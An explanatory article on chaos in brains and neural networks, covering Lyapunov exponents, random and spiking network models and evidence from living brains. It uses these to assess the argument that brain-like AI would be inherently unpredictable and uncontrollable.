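# Chaos in brains and neural networks, and whether it makes brain-like AI unpredictable or uncontrollable

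## What do chaos, prediction and control mean for a neural network?

A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no randomness, but nobody can forecast its detailed future for long because tiny differences in its state grow until they are as large as the system's range allows. Weather is the standard example, and brains may be another. The basic design of artificial neural networks came from brains, so some researchers have asked whether AI systems are unpredictable in the same way, and whether that would put them beyond human control.

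The pessimistic answer rests on four premises:

1. Brains are chaotic.
2. AI built like a brain inherits the chaos.
3. Chaos rules out the prediction and control that people need over such a system.
4. The safety of AI depends on that kind of prediction and control.

If all four hold, nobody can make brain-like AI reliably safe. The argument does not seem to have a standard statement, and its parts come from different sources. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a version of the inheritance premise for language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It argues that the chaotic dynamics of deep networks amplify hardware rounding errors and so produce unpredictable behaviour, which it treats as a possible benefit because it could be a basis for lifelike autonomy. The claims about brains and the limits of prediction appear in an investigation by the research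 group AI Impacts, but the group's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) mostly makes the reverse argument, that chaos in human brains limits what a superintelligent machine could forecast about people.

The argument holds only if safety requires the same kind of prediction that chaos rules out.

### States, trajectories and attractors

The state of a system is the full set of numbers that describes it at one moment, and its trajectory is the path those numbers trace over time. A dynamical system is a rule that takes each state to the next. A recurrent network is a neural network whose activity feeds back into itself. Its state is the list of its model neurons' activity levels, and the rule computes each neuron's next level from a weighted sum of the other neurons' outputs. The weights are parameters, not part of the state. They normally stay fixed during a run and change only in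 training.

Such a rule is deterministic, meaning each state has exactly one future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) traces much of the popular confusion about chaos to equating determinism with predictability. A chaotic system is deterministic but largely unpredictable.

Many systems settle into an attractor, a set of states that nearby trajectories approach. It can be a fixed point (a state the rule leaves unchanged), a repeating cycle, or a mixture of rhythms that never quite line up, as with the tides. In a chaotic attractor, the trajectory wanders within a bounded set of states without ever repeating.

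The logistic map, x → r·x(1 − x), shows most of this. It has one variable, x, between 0 and 1, and one parameter, r. Edward Lorenz used it in the 1960s to illustrate irregular behaviour in climate systems, and the biologist Robert May made it widely known in 1976, partly as a crude model of an animal population. At r = 2.8, almost every starting value leads to 0.643. At r = 3.3, x alternates forever between 0.479 and 0.824, and at r = 4 it never settles. A qualitative change like this, as a parameter crosses a critical value, is called a bifurcation. Chaos first appears near r = 3.57, but around r = 3.83 the map returns to a cycle of three values, so no single threshold separates order from chaos.

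So chaos is a property of a rule at particular parameter settings, not of a whole family of systems. This weakens the simplest form of the inheritance premise, because two networks with the same wiring plan but different weights may differ in whether they are chaotic.

### How fast a small error grows

When r = 4, the rule is x → 4x(1 − x). We can run it from two starting values that differ by one millionth.

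| Step | Run from 0.3 | Run from 0.300001 | Gap | Gap under exact doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 | 0.00102 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 | 1.049 |

The two runs match to three decimal places for the first ten steps, but by step 20 they are at opposite ends of the range.

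A single step multiplies a small gap by the steepness of the rule at that point, here |4 − 8x|. Near 0 and 1 the factor is close to 4. Between 3/8 and 5/8 it is below 1 and the gap shrinks; this happens from step 2 to step 3 of the run above, where x is 0.538 and the gap falls to about a third of its size. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, averages the logarithms of these factors along a long trajectory:

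λ = limit, for large n, of (1/n) × [ln|f′(x₀)| + ln|f′(x₁)| + … + ln|f′(xₙ₋₁)|]

where f′ is the slope of the rule. A positive λ means that small differences grow on average, a negative one that they die out. For this map λ equals ln 2, about 0.693 per step, from all but a countable set of starting points. Knill (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent*, proves it with a change of variable that turns the map's curve into a tent whose slope is 2 or −2 everywhere, so that every factor in the average is exactly 2. At r = 2.8, by contrast, λ at the fixed point is ln 0.8, or −0.22, and a small gap loses a fifth of its size at each step. The Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time in which a small error grows about 2.7-fold. For the map at r = 4 it is 1.44 steps.

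A network of N neurons has N exponents, because a small difference between two of its states can point in N independent directions. Clark (2026) explains in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* that a matrix of slopes replaces the single slope, and the exponents are the growth rates of the product of those matrices along a trajectory. Almost any disturbance has some component in the fastest-growing direction, and that component soon outgrows the rest, so "the" Lyapunov exponent usually means the largest one.

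A positive exponent alone is not enough for chaos. The rule x → 1.1x multiplies every gap by 1.1, but its values grow without limit. The working definition of chaos is bounded, non-repeating behaviour of a deterministic system with a positive largest exponent. Mathematicians and scientists have no agreed definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists counterexamples to all the usual candidates. It also notes that an exponential curve will fit any growth in uncertainty, so a rising curve over a short stretch of noisy data from a brain or AI system is weak evidence of chaos.

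### The prediction horizon

How long does a forecast last? Suppose the forecaster knows the starting state with an error ε and can tolerate an error Δ. While it stays small, the error after time t is about ε·e^(λt). The forecast fails when this reaches Δ, and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.000001, the logarithm is 13.8, and dividing by 0.693 gives 20 steps, which matches the table. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely lengthens the horizon by only ln(1000)/ln 2, or about ten steps, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision. Knill runs the example with a starting error of 10⁻¹⁶, near the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, and the error still reaches order one at step 53. Doubling a horizon of 20 steps requires improving the precision from one part in a million to one part in a million million.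 Halving λ would also double the horizon, without a more precise measurement.

The same arithmetic applies to a physical system like pinball. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces.

The formula is a rough guide at best. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive it in *Predictability*, a review of the physics, but call it "too naive" for realistic systems. The exponent is a long-run average, and error growth varies along the trajectory, so some forecasts last much longer than others. The exponent also describes infinitesimal errors, while real forecasters start with sizeable ones. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* shows why this matters in systems with both fast and slow parts. The fastest part sets the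 exponent, but its errors stop growing once they are as large as its small range of variation. The leading exponent may then be unrelated to how long the slow part stays predictable. Weather works like this, and brains plausibly do too, since electrical pulses last about a millisecond and decisions take far longer. A Lyapunov time measured on pulses would not by itself give the prediction horizon for a decision.

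### Noise, complexity and ignorance of the rules

People also call a system unpredictable for reasons that have nothing to do with chaos, and the remedies differ.

Noise is random disturbance from outside the model's rules. Chaos can amplify noise but does not need it. *Role of chaos for the validity of statistical mechanics laws* (2008) uses "chaos" only for deterministic systems, which produce new information at a finite rate, and "noise" for random processes in continuous quantities, where the rate is infinite. The two are harder to tell apart in measurements. In *Chaos or Noise*, Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues point out that anyone who wrote the program behind a signal knows which it is, but that a finite recording with limited resolution may not be enough to tell. For example, Brownian motion, the jitter of a particle in a liquid, fits a random model, a chaotic one and even a regular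 deterministic one. This ambiguity is a serious obstacle for claims about living brains and a much smaller one for artificial networks, whose rules are known.

For systems that contain some randomness by design, Boffetta and colleagues distinguish comparing two trajectories under the same random disturbances from comparing them under different ones. If the trajectories diverge only when the disturbances differ, the randomness causes the divergence, whereas divergence under identical disturbances points to the system's dynamics. Language models usually pick each word partly by a random draw, so getting two different answers to the same question doesn't show whether the model is chaotic.

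A system's complexity doesn't determine whether it is chaotic. The logistic map can be chaotic with only one variable, while a network with billions of connections may settle to a fixed point. A larger network's state is harder to measure or write down, but size alone doesn't make errors grow exponentially.

Prediction can also fail because the forecaster doesn't fully know the rules. A weather model may omit something about the atmosphere, and RealClimate (2005), a blog by climate scientists, notes that errors of this kind would make models diverge from reality within days, however accurate their starting conditions. The operators of a trained network, by contrast, can have the exact value of every weight, but they often don't understand why those weights produce a given behaviour. That lack of understanding matters a good deal for safety, but it would remain even if every Lyapunov exponent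 were negative and the network were not chaotic.

Operators of a digital network can also copy its state exactly. With ε = 0, there is no error to amplify, so a second run with the same operations in the same order repeats the first, even if the network is chaotic. In practice, runs often differ, and *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* describes why. Computers round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions, and large parallel machines do not keep to one order. Fixing the order takes engineering work but is physically possible. Nobody can copy and rerun the atmosphere or a living brain in this way.

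### Exact prediction, statistical prediction and control

Exact prediction gives the outcome of one run. Statistical prediction gives averages, rates or probabilities over many runs, and it often remains possible when a system is chaotic. For the logistic map at r = 4, knowing the starting value of x to six decimals is not enough to predict x at step 100. But the long-run distribution is known exactly. From almost any starting value, x spends a third of its time below 1/4, a third between 1/4 and 3/4, and a third above 3/4.

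Weather and climate are related in the same way, since climate is the statistics of weather. Iowa State University's *Initial Conditions and Boundary Conditions* explains this with a ball falling through rows of pegs. After enough rows, the spread of landing places depends only on where the pegs are, not on where the ball started. Adding greenhouse gases is like moving some of the pegs. Forecasters also use statistics over shorter periods, running a model from many slightly different starting points and reporting, for example, that it rained in 30 per cent of the runs. An AI developer can similarly run a system thousands of times and count the failures.

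Researchers are re-examining the familiar limit of about two weeks for weather forecasts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) argues that the limit is considerably longer. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) considers whether accurate AI weather models lack the atmosphere's sensitivity to small disturbances.

Statistical prediction can also fail. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. The statistics may themselves drift unpredictably, or the system may have several modes of behaviour, and its starting state determines which one it enters. Rare events are a third problem, because a failure that occurs once in ten million runs will probably not show up in a thousand tests, whether or not the system is chaotic.

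Control means keeping a system in a desired range of behaviour, or moving it there, by choosing inputs or changing parameters. A controller that measures and corrects the state often only has to predict as far as the next correction, and small, well-timed nudges can hold some chaotic systems on a regular path. AI Impacts calls the weather partly controllable, for instance by seeding clouds, provided the inputs change daily to keep up with growing uncertainty. In a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one respondent gave the example of an expert pinball player, who cannot predict the ball many bounces ahead but plays to keep it out of the most chaotic regions of the table. Sometimes control needs no forecast of the trajectory. For example, lowering the parameter r of the logistic map from 4 to 2.8 makes it settle at 0.643 from almost any starting point.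 Prediction does not guarantee control either, since astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead but cannot prevent them.

The premise that chaos rules out "prediction and control" therefore combines at least three claims. The claim about exact long-range prediction is well founded wherever the starting error is above zero. The claims about rates and control do not follow from it and need evidence about the particular system.

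### Which AI systems are brain-like?

The term "brain-like" covers systems that have little in common except that they were loosely inspired by neurons. They differ in what counts as their state and what counts as time, and therefore in how chaos could arise.

| Kind of system | Its state | How small differences could grow |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation: a simulation of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour | Every simulated quantity, such as cell voltages | Through the same dynamics as in the original brain |
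| Recurrent rate network | A smoothed firing rate for each neuron | Through feedback between neurons |
| Spiking network | Cell voltages, with neurons sending brief pulses | Through feedback, including shifts in the timing of pulses |
| Brain-inspired chip | The state of the network it runs and, in analogue designs, of the circuits | As in that network, with physical noise added in analogue designs |
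| Ordinary feedforward network | The activity in the current layer | From one layer to the next |
| Language model writing text | The text so far, with stored intermediate results | Within each pass, and again when a changed word feeds back |
| Looped model: one that applies the same block repeatedly to an internal state before answering | That internal state | From one repetition to the next |

An emulation is the most likely to inherit chaos from brains, since its purpose is to copy a brain's dynamics. Rate networks are the next most likely. Clark notes that the chaotic phase of a random rate network has long served as a model of spontaneous activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. However, these networks are drastically simplified, and their weights are random, whereas a useful system's weights are trained.

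The terms of chaos theory apply only loosely to an ordinary feedforward network. Researchers describe "ordered" and "chaotic" phases in untrained deep networks, treating depth as time. But the signal passes through a fixed number of layers, so the long-run limit in the definition of λ does not exist, and they measure amplification over a finite depth instead. Large amplification may still matter in practice, but it isn't evidence that the network has a chaotic attractor.

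Language models and looped models fall between these cases. Both are built as ordinary trained networks, but they feed some of their output back in, so they have a state that evolves over many steps. Neither copies the dynamics of a brain, so we could learn little about them from whether the cortex is chaotic. We have to measure their Lyapunov exponents directly.

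## How does chaos arise in networks of simple model neurons?

Strong random connections are enough to make a network of very simple neurons chaotic. Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers showed this in 1988, in a model that theorists still use as their standard example. It is better understood mathematically than any realistic brain model, and researchers have since changed its features one at a time to see which ones the chaos depends on.

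### The 1988 random network

The network has N neurons. Neuron i has one variable, x_i, which represents its input current and changes according to

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j)

The term −x_i pulls the neuron's current back towards zero. The S-shaped function tanh turns that current into the neuron's output. It is close to x when x is small and levels off at −1 and 1 (outputs are relative to a baseline, so they can be negative). J_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. Each strength is an independent random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance g²/N, and then stays fixed. Dividing by N keeps the total input to a neuron about the same size in small and large networks, which leaves the coupling strength g as the only parameter that matters. The unit of time is the neuron's time constant, typically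 about 10 milliseconds in such models.

Silence, with every x_i at zero, is a fixed point for any g. It is stable if tiny activity dies out. When activity is tiny, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, and the equation becomes linear: dx/dt = (J − I)x, where I is the identity matrix. Its solutions are combinations of activity patterns, one for each eigenvalue μ of J, and each pattern grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the real part of μ, minus 1. As Clark recounts, the eigenvalues of a large random matrix of this kind spread evenly over a disk of radius g in the complex plane, so the highest growth rate is g − 1. When g is below 1, every pattern dies out and the network falls silent. When g is above 1, the disk extends past the line where the real part equals 1, and some patterns grow. The share of the disk's area beyond that line gives the share of patterns that grow, which is about 1.6 per cent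 at g = 1.1 and about 11 per cent at g = 1.5.

The tanh limits this growth. No neuron's output exceeds 1 in size, so the input to neuron i can never exceed the sum of the sizes of its connections. If x_i grows beyond that sum in size, the −x_i term outweighs the input and pulls x_i back towards zero. The activity therefore stays bounded, but it cannot settle back to rest at zero.

That alone does not make it chaotic. The network could move to another fixed point or into a repeating cycle, and a network of only two such neurons can do nothing more complicated. *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks* (2012) calculates that, at the transition, the average number of fixed points jumps from one to a number that grows exponentially with N.

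Mean-field theory, which replaces the whole network with one typical neuron, shows that a large network does not settle when g is above 1. The typical neuron receives the sum of very many small inputs, which behaves like a random signal with bell-curve statistics. Because the inputs come from neurons just like it, the signal's statistics have to match those of the neuron's own output. Below g = 1, the only solution is silence. Above g = 1, there is a solution in which the correlation between a neuron's activity now and its activity later decays to zero. This activity is neither a fixed point, where the correlation would stay constant, nor a cycle, where it would keep returning. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, summarise the 1988 result that, for very large N, chaos is the only stable solution above the critical coupling.

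Just above the transition the chaos is weak, with a largest Lyapunov exponent of about (g − 1)²/2. At g = 1.1 that gives 0.005 per time constant, so with a time constant of 10 milliseconds the Lyapunov time is about 2 seconds. The activity fluctuates much faster, over roughly 0.17 seconds. Someone who knew the state to one part in a million could therefore forecast the network for nearly half a minute, or well over a hundred fluctuations. At strong coupling the exponent grows only with the logarithm of g.

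### The whole Lyapunov spectrum

We need all N Lyapunov exponents, not just the largest, to count the independent directions in which small disturbances to the network grow. Listed from largest to smallest, the exponents make up the Lyapunov spectrum, which theorists use to estimate two further quantities.

The Lyapunov exponents can be used to estimate the dimension of the attractor. The sum of the k largest exponents is the rate at which a small k-dimensional volume of states grows. If a system has the exponents 0.3, 0, −0.2 and −0.4, lengths and areas grow at rate 0.3 and three-dimensional volumes at rate 0.1, while four-dimensional volumes shrink at rate 0.3. Growth and shrinkage therefore balance somewhere between three and four dimensions, and a formula by James Kaplan and James Yorke interpolates to get 3 + 0.1/0.4 = 3.25. They conjectured that this equals the true dimension of the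 attractor, but mathematicians have proved it only in special cases.

The other quantity is the entropy rate, the rate at which the dynamics turn unmeasurably small differences into visible ones. It is at most the sum of the positive exponents, and equals that sum under suitable conditions. In the example, the sum is 0.3, or about 0.43 bits per unit of time. A forecaster would need new measurements at about that rate to keep a forecast equally precise.

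Engelken and colleagues computed the full spectrum of the 1988 network by simulating it together with a set of tiny disturbances in different directions and recording how much each grew or shrank. The disturbances would all have turned toward the fastest-growing direction, so the program repeatedly set them back at right angles to each other.

The shape of the spectrum did not depend on the size of the network. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the number of growing directions, the entropy rate and the attractor dimension, which physicists call extensive chaos. But the largest exponent soon levels off as N increases. In this model, a bigger network therefore takes more measurements to track, but errors do not grow any faster.

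The attractor also occupies surprisingly little of the available space. In continuous time, its dimension peaked at less than a tenth of the number of neurons. The −x_i terms shrink volumes of states at the same average rate however strong the coupling is. Strong coupling also pushes most neurons onto the flat ends of the tanh curve, where a small change in input hardly alters the output. The one-tenth limit does not apply to networks that update in discrete steps, as digital ones do, because both the dimension and the entropy rate were much larger when the time steps were long.

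These results came from simulations. The 1988 paper had listed calculating the full distribution of exponents as an open problem, and Clark solved it for large N in October 2026. Clark first chooses a threshold s and alters the equation for small disturbances so that every exponent drops by s. The exponents that started below s now belong to decaying directions. To count these directions, Clark gives the disturbance equation a single kick and finds the one response that dies away both forward and backward in time. In this response, the decaying part of the kick continues forward in time and the growing part extends backward. The share that continues forward, averaged over all possible kicks, equals the fraction of decaying directions, and this is exact for a network of any size.

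Computing that share for a large network takes two more tools. Regularisation, a small penalty on the size of the response, picks out the right response. The cavity method then adds one neuron to the network, works out how it and the other neurons affect one another, and requires it to behave like the rest. This gives equations for a single neuron, which a computer can solve. The solutions agree closely with simulations of 4,096 neurons.

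Clark's main unproved assumption is that two limits can be taken in either order. The exact count requires the penalty to go to zero before the network becomes infinitely large, but the cavity calculation has to take the limits in the opposite order. Theorists routinely make the same assumption about random matrices, and the agreement with simulations supports it here. It still needs a proof, because in some spiking networks the order of two similar limits determines whether the network counts as stable.

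AI models did much of the work. Clark had thought the problem intractable until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a derivation whose results matched simulations. The model worked for 100 minutes from a short prompt in an existing session. Clark then worked out the simpler derivation described above with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which also wrote the code.

A positive exponent means that two slightly different states of the whole network move apart. In *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon (2026) asked instead whether one neuron's past determines its future. They found that it can in an infinitely large network if tanh is replaced by the error function, another smooth S-shaped curve. A perfect continuous record of one neuron then determines everything it will do, even though the network is chaotic and the forecaster knows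 nothing about its wiring. This fails with tanh, which looks almost the same on a graph, so perfect predictability of this kind probably has little practical importance. Their result for imperfect records is more useful. They forecast single neurons in a simulated network of 10,000 and found that the forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of the amount of detail resolved in the record, so better data bring the same diminishing returns as in the logistic map.

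### Spiking networks and the balance of excitation and inhibition

Real neurons send brief pulses, or spikes, while those in the 1988 model have a smooth output. The smooth model is a fair substitute only under some conditions. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, a 2025 review, describes work showing that spiking networks can undergo the same kind of transition to chaos if their synapses, the connections between neurons, act slowly compared with the typical gap between spikes. With fast synapses, the chaos is of a different kind.

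Work on chaos in spiking networks began with the puzzle of why neurons in the cortex fire irregularly. Each has thousands of inputs, and if these were weak and independent, their sum would be nearly constant and the neuron would fire at almost regular intervals. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky proposed an explanation in *Chaos in neuronal networks with balanced excitatory and inhibitory activity* (1996). In their network, each neuron has about K inputs, with strengths proportional to 1/√K, which is much stronger than 1/K. The total excitation is then proportional to √K. For K = 1,000, it is about 32 times what a neuron needs to fire, and the total inhibition is about as large. The two nearly cancel, leaving fluctuations about the size of the firing threshold, so the neuron fires irregularly.

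This balance needs no tuning, because when excitation exceeds inhibition, the inhibitory neurons fire more and reduce the activity. The resulting state is strongly chaotic even when the external input is constant. In their fuller theory, *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits*, van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky found that the network is extremely sensitive to small changes in its state, and that correlations between neurons vanish as the network grows.

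The same network's average activity is easy to predict, even for an observer who cannot say which neuron will fire next. It rises linearly with the external input, although the individual neurons are highly nonlinear, and it follows changes in the input faster than a single neuron could. For a version with only inhibitory neurons, Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, give the average firing rate as approximately I₀/(J₀τ), where I₀ sets the external input, J₀ the connection strength and τ the neuron's time constant. With I₀ = 0.1, J₀ = 1 and τ = 0.01 seconds, this comes to 10 spikes per second. The formula does not depend on which neurons are connected to each other, and it matched simulations well.

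### Stable chaos

Monteforte and Wolf simulated an inhibitory network of up to 100,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In this model, a neuron's voltage drifts towards a target, and the neuron fires and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. The network is hard to classify because its firing was as irregular as in other balanced networks, but every Lyapunov exponent was negative, apart from the zero exponent that belongs to shifts along the trajectory itself. Infinitesimal differences died out within about one neuronal time constant.

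Then they deleted a single spike. The neurons it would have inhibited fired slightly more, which inhibited others, and on average one extra spike made up for the missing one. The overall firing rate barely changed, but the detailed pattern of spikes diverged exponentially from the original, at a rate of about 0.9 times the number of spikes that a neuron receives per second. With 1,000 inputs per neuron, each firing 10 times a second, the difference grew 2.7-fold about every tenth of a millisecond.

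*How Chaotic is the Balanced State?* (2013) explains why the small differences disappear. Suppose two runs have the same spikes in the same order but with slightly different timing. When a neuron receives a spike, the neuron's new timing error is a weighted average of earlier timing errors, and averaging cannot make errors grow. The argument no longer holds if a disturbance removes a spike or changes the order.

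Monteforte and Wolf describe the network's possible states as a tangle of thin tubes around stable trajectories. Two states converge if they are in the same tube and diverge if they are in neighbouring tubes. A disturbance of size ε makes the network diverge from its original trajectory with probability 1 − exp(−ε/r), where r is the typical radius of a tube. The probability is about 10 per cent for a disturbance a tenth of that radius, and about 95 per cent for one three times the radius.

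The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KN), so a hundred times as many neurons means tubes a tenth as wide. A network of any fixed size is stable, because small enough errors always die out, but if N goes to infinity before the error size goes to zero, the tubes vanish and even the tiniest error grows. Networks of even simpler neurons that are only on or off behave similarly. *Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* (2020) connects the shrinking tubes to the infinite Lyapunov exponent that theorists had calculated for very large networks.

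A finite network of this kind is not chaotic under the working definition, which requires a positive exponent. Even so, nobody can predict its behavior from measurements coarser than the tubes. A digital simulation should be much more predictable, since its rounding errors are usually far smaller than the tubes. Whether a spiking network is predictable in practice therefore depends on the size of the likely errors as well as the exponent.

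Whether the exponents are negative depends on small details of the neurons. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) built a model neuron in which they could adjust how sharply a spike begins. A sharper onset makes each neuron more unstable during the upswing to a spike, but it also shortens the upswing, so an incoming spike is less likely to arrive during it. As they sharpened the onset, the largest exponent first rose and then fell. In inhibitory networks of finite size it eventually reached zero, and beyond that point the network was stable. Before that point the chaos became sparse, with long, nearly stable stretches interrupted by short bursts in which a few neurons caused almost all the divergence. Adding strong enough excitation kept the network chaotic however sharp the onset.

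Throughout these changes, firing rates, irregularity and correlations looked much the same in chaotic and stable networks. Irregular firing in recordings from a living brain may therefore not be reliable evidence of chaos.

### How external input suppresses chaos

The networks described so far run by themselves or with constant input. A brain, or an AI system in use, mostly receives changing input, which tends to reduce chaos.

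The reason is easiest to see when the 1988 network updates in discrete steps and has no −x_i term. Clark gives the largest exponent that Lutz Molgedey, Johannes Schuchhardt and Heinz Schuster derived for this case in 1992:

λ = ln(g × s)

Here s is the root-mean-square slope of the tanh curve at the points the neurons visit. Near silence the slope is 1, so λ = ln g and the threshold is again g = 1. Fluctuating input pushes more neurons onto the flat parts of the curve, which lowers s. If the input lowers s to 0.6 in a network with g = 1.5, then λ = ln 0.9, or about −0.1, and the network is no longer chaotic.

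In continuous time, the input also keeps changing the state, so the directions in which small differences grow keep changing too, and a difference has less time to build up along any of them. *Optimal Sequence Memory in Driven Random Networks* (2018) finds that this moves the transition to chaos to considerably stronger coupling than the local stability of the network would suggest. In 2010, Kanaka Rajan, Larry Abbott and Haim Sompolinsky had studied the suppression of chaos by periodic input. Engelken and colleagues found that rapidly fluctuating input changed the whole Lyapunov spectrum of their simulated network. The largest exponent, the entropy rate and the attractor dimension all fell as the input became stronger, and the entropy rate dropped to zero when the input was strong enough.

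When the chaos is gone, the network converges to the same trajectory from almost any starting state. That trajectory can still look very complicated, because it follows the input. Reproducing it requires knowing the input but not the starting state. Copies of the network converge only if they all receive exactly the same input, since independent noise in each would keep them apart.

Chaos is harder to suppress in balanced spiking networks. When Guillaume Lajoie and co-workers drove such networks with input about as strong as the signals between the neurons, the networks still had positive Lyapunov exponents. Even so, the responses varied much less than the word "chaos" suggests. In *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks*, Lajoie, Thivierge and Shea-Brown (2014) repeated one input 2,000 times from different starting states and measured how much a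 neuron's spike train varied. The variability was 1.12 bits per time unit of about an eighth of a second, compared with 3.67 bits for a neuron firing purely at random at the same rate. Some spikes recurred on nearly every run, while others appeared on only some runs.

A chaotic network can still process information reliably. Lajoie, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Encoding in Balanced Networks*, trained a simple classifier to tell which of two very similar inputs a chaotic network had received. The classifier did this easily using spike times at a resolution of tens of milliseconds, often from only a small group of neurons. It could not distinguish inputs that differed too little, because the variability caused by chaos obscured the difference.

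### Heavy-tailed connection strengths

The 1988 model uses a bell curve for connection strengths because it makes the mathematics easier. Measured connection strengths in the mammalian cortex, the hippocampus and the fruit fly brain have heavy tails, meaning that most are weak and a few are far stronger than a bell curve would predict.

Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the bell curve with a family of distributions whose tails are set by a number α. The bell curve is the case α = 2, and smaller values give heavier tails. In earlier theory, an infinitely large heavy-tailed network is chaotic at any coupling strength, because the eigenvalues of its connection matrix no longer fit inside any disk. Xie and colleagues found that finite networks do have a threshold, which falls in proportion to 1/(ln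 N)^(1/α) as the number of neurons N grows. With α = 1, going from a thousand neurons to a million roughly halves the critical coupling. Their calculation redraws the connections at every step to simplify the mathematics, but in simulations with fixed connections, the transitions to chaos clustered around the predicted threshold.

Above the threshold, the heavy-tailed networks stayed close to the edge of chaos over a wide range of coupling strengths, with a largest exponent near zero. Their attractors also had fewer dimensions than those of bell-curve networks. When the tails were very heavy (α below 1), very strong coupling made the dynamics stable again. If the brain's connection strengths are heavy-tailed in this way, its chaos may be slower and lower-dimensional than that of the 1988 model. An emulation with the right average connection strength but the wrong distribution could have quite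 different dynamics from the original.

### How far random wiring can stand in for a brain or a trained system

Random networks make it plausible that brains are chaotic, because strong enough feedback produces chaos even with simple neurons and no special design. This also holds in some more realistic models. *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (2015) considers sparse wiring and several populations of neurons, and finds a transition from a fixed point to chaos much like the one in the original model.

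The location of the threshold is far less robust. In the same work, large networks are chaotic at every coupling strength if the curve from input to output is sharp enough. Spike onset, heavy tails and changing input also affect the threshold, so g = 1 looks like a fact about one model. To apply it to a piece of cortex, a theorist would need to know most of what the model leaves out. The results about size are more informative, but they assume that a larger network is just more of the same random wiring, whereas a larger brain or AI system usually has more structure as well.

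The circular law and the mean-field theory both assume that the connections are independent random draws. Training a network breaks this assumption because it adjusts the connections together to produce a particular behaviour. Engelken and colleagues started with 200 neurons in the chaotic regime, at g = 1.5, and trained the network to produce a sine wave. Their method kept the original random connections and added one simple pattern on top. After training, the largest exponent was zero and the network ran in a regular cycle, even though its random connections alone would have made it chaotic.

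## Is the living brain chaotic?

The most direct test for chaos is to run a system twice from almost the same state, which is impossible with a living brain. Researchers instead look for signs of chaos in recordings, disturb the brain slightly many times and average the effects, or run paired, realistic simulations of brain tissue. Recordings provide good evidence of chaos in a few small preparations, but not in the brain as a whole. For the cortex, the best evidence comes from disturbances and simulations.

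### Single cells and small circuits

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used data from the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre, to develop the standard equations of a nerve impulse. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), which largely follows a 2003 review by Henri Korn and Philippe Faure, notes that these equations have four variables and can produce rest, regular firing or chaos. Experimenters have seen similar behaviour in the real axon, although some of their electrical and chemical conditions were far from natural.

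The evidence from other invertebrates is uneven. Neurons from the mouth region of the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* showed signs of chaos, but the recording was short and its statistics changed over time. A neuron of another mollusc, *Aplysia*, has two stable patterns of activity and fires in irregular bursts, which suggests chaos but could have other causes. In the spiny lobster, one of the neurons that drive the stomach's rhythm operates near a bifurcation and can switch between regular and chaotic firing.

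AI Impacts treats the guinea pig's inferior olive, a region of the brainstem, as an unambiguous case of chaos. Its neurons oscillate regularly by themselves but become chaotic when connected, as two pendulums do when one hangs from the other. The attractor had an estimated dimension of 2.85, and small errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, a Lyapunov time of about 7 to 14 milliseconds.

Experiments on the retina give a different kind of evidence. When researchers flashed a light fewer than nine times a second, the retinas of salamanders and people responded the same way to every flash. Above nine flashes a second the response repeated every second flash, above 12 it repeated every fourth, and above 15 it stopped repeating. The logistic map becomes chaotic through the same series of doublings, and noise alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

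Some chaotic neurons become regular once they join a network, and the regular neurons of the inferior olive become chaotic. Isolated neurons from the cortex seem to be very regular. *Philosophy of the Spike* (Brette, 2015) describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into a neuron in a slice of brain, and the neuron fired at the same times on each trial, to within about a millisecond. So if the cortex is chaotic, the chaos probably comes mainly from the connections between neurons, as it does in random networks.

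### Smell and the olfactory bulb

In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Walter Freeman made chaos part of a theory of perception. He recorded from rabbits' olfactory bulbs, the first brain region to process smells. He proposed that the bulb's background activity is chaotic and becomes nearly periodic when the rabbit smells an odor it has learned.

The theory relies on the fact that chaotic attractors contain many unstable repeating cycles, so a trajectory passes close to one cycle, follows it briefly and leaves. If each learned smell stabilised a different cycle, the bulb could store many memories in one attractor and retrieve any of them quickly. AI Impacts accepts this interpretation and lists similar experiments on monkeys, rats, cats and chickens, in which a stimulus sharply changed apparently chaotic activity.

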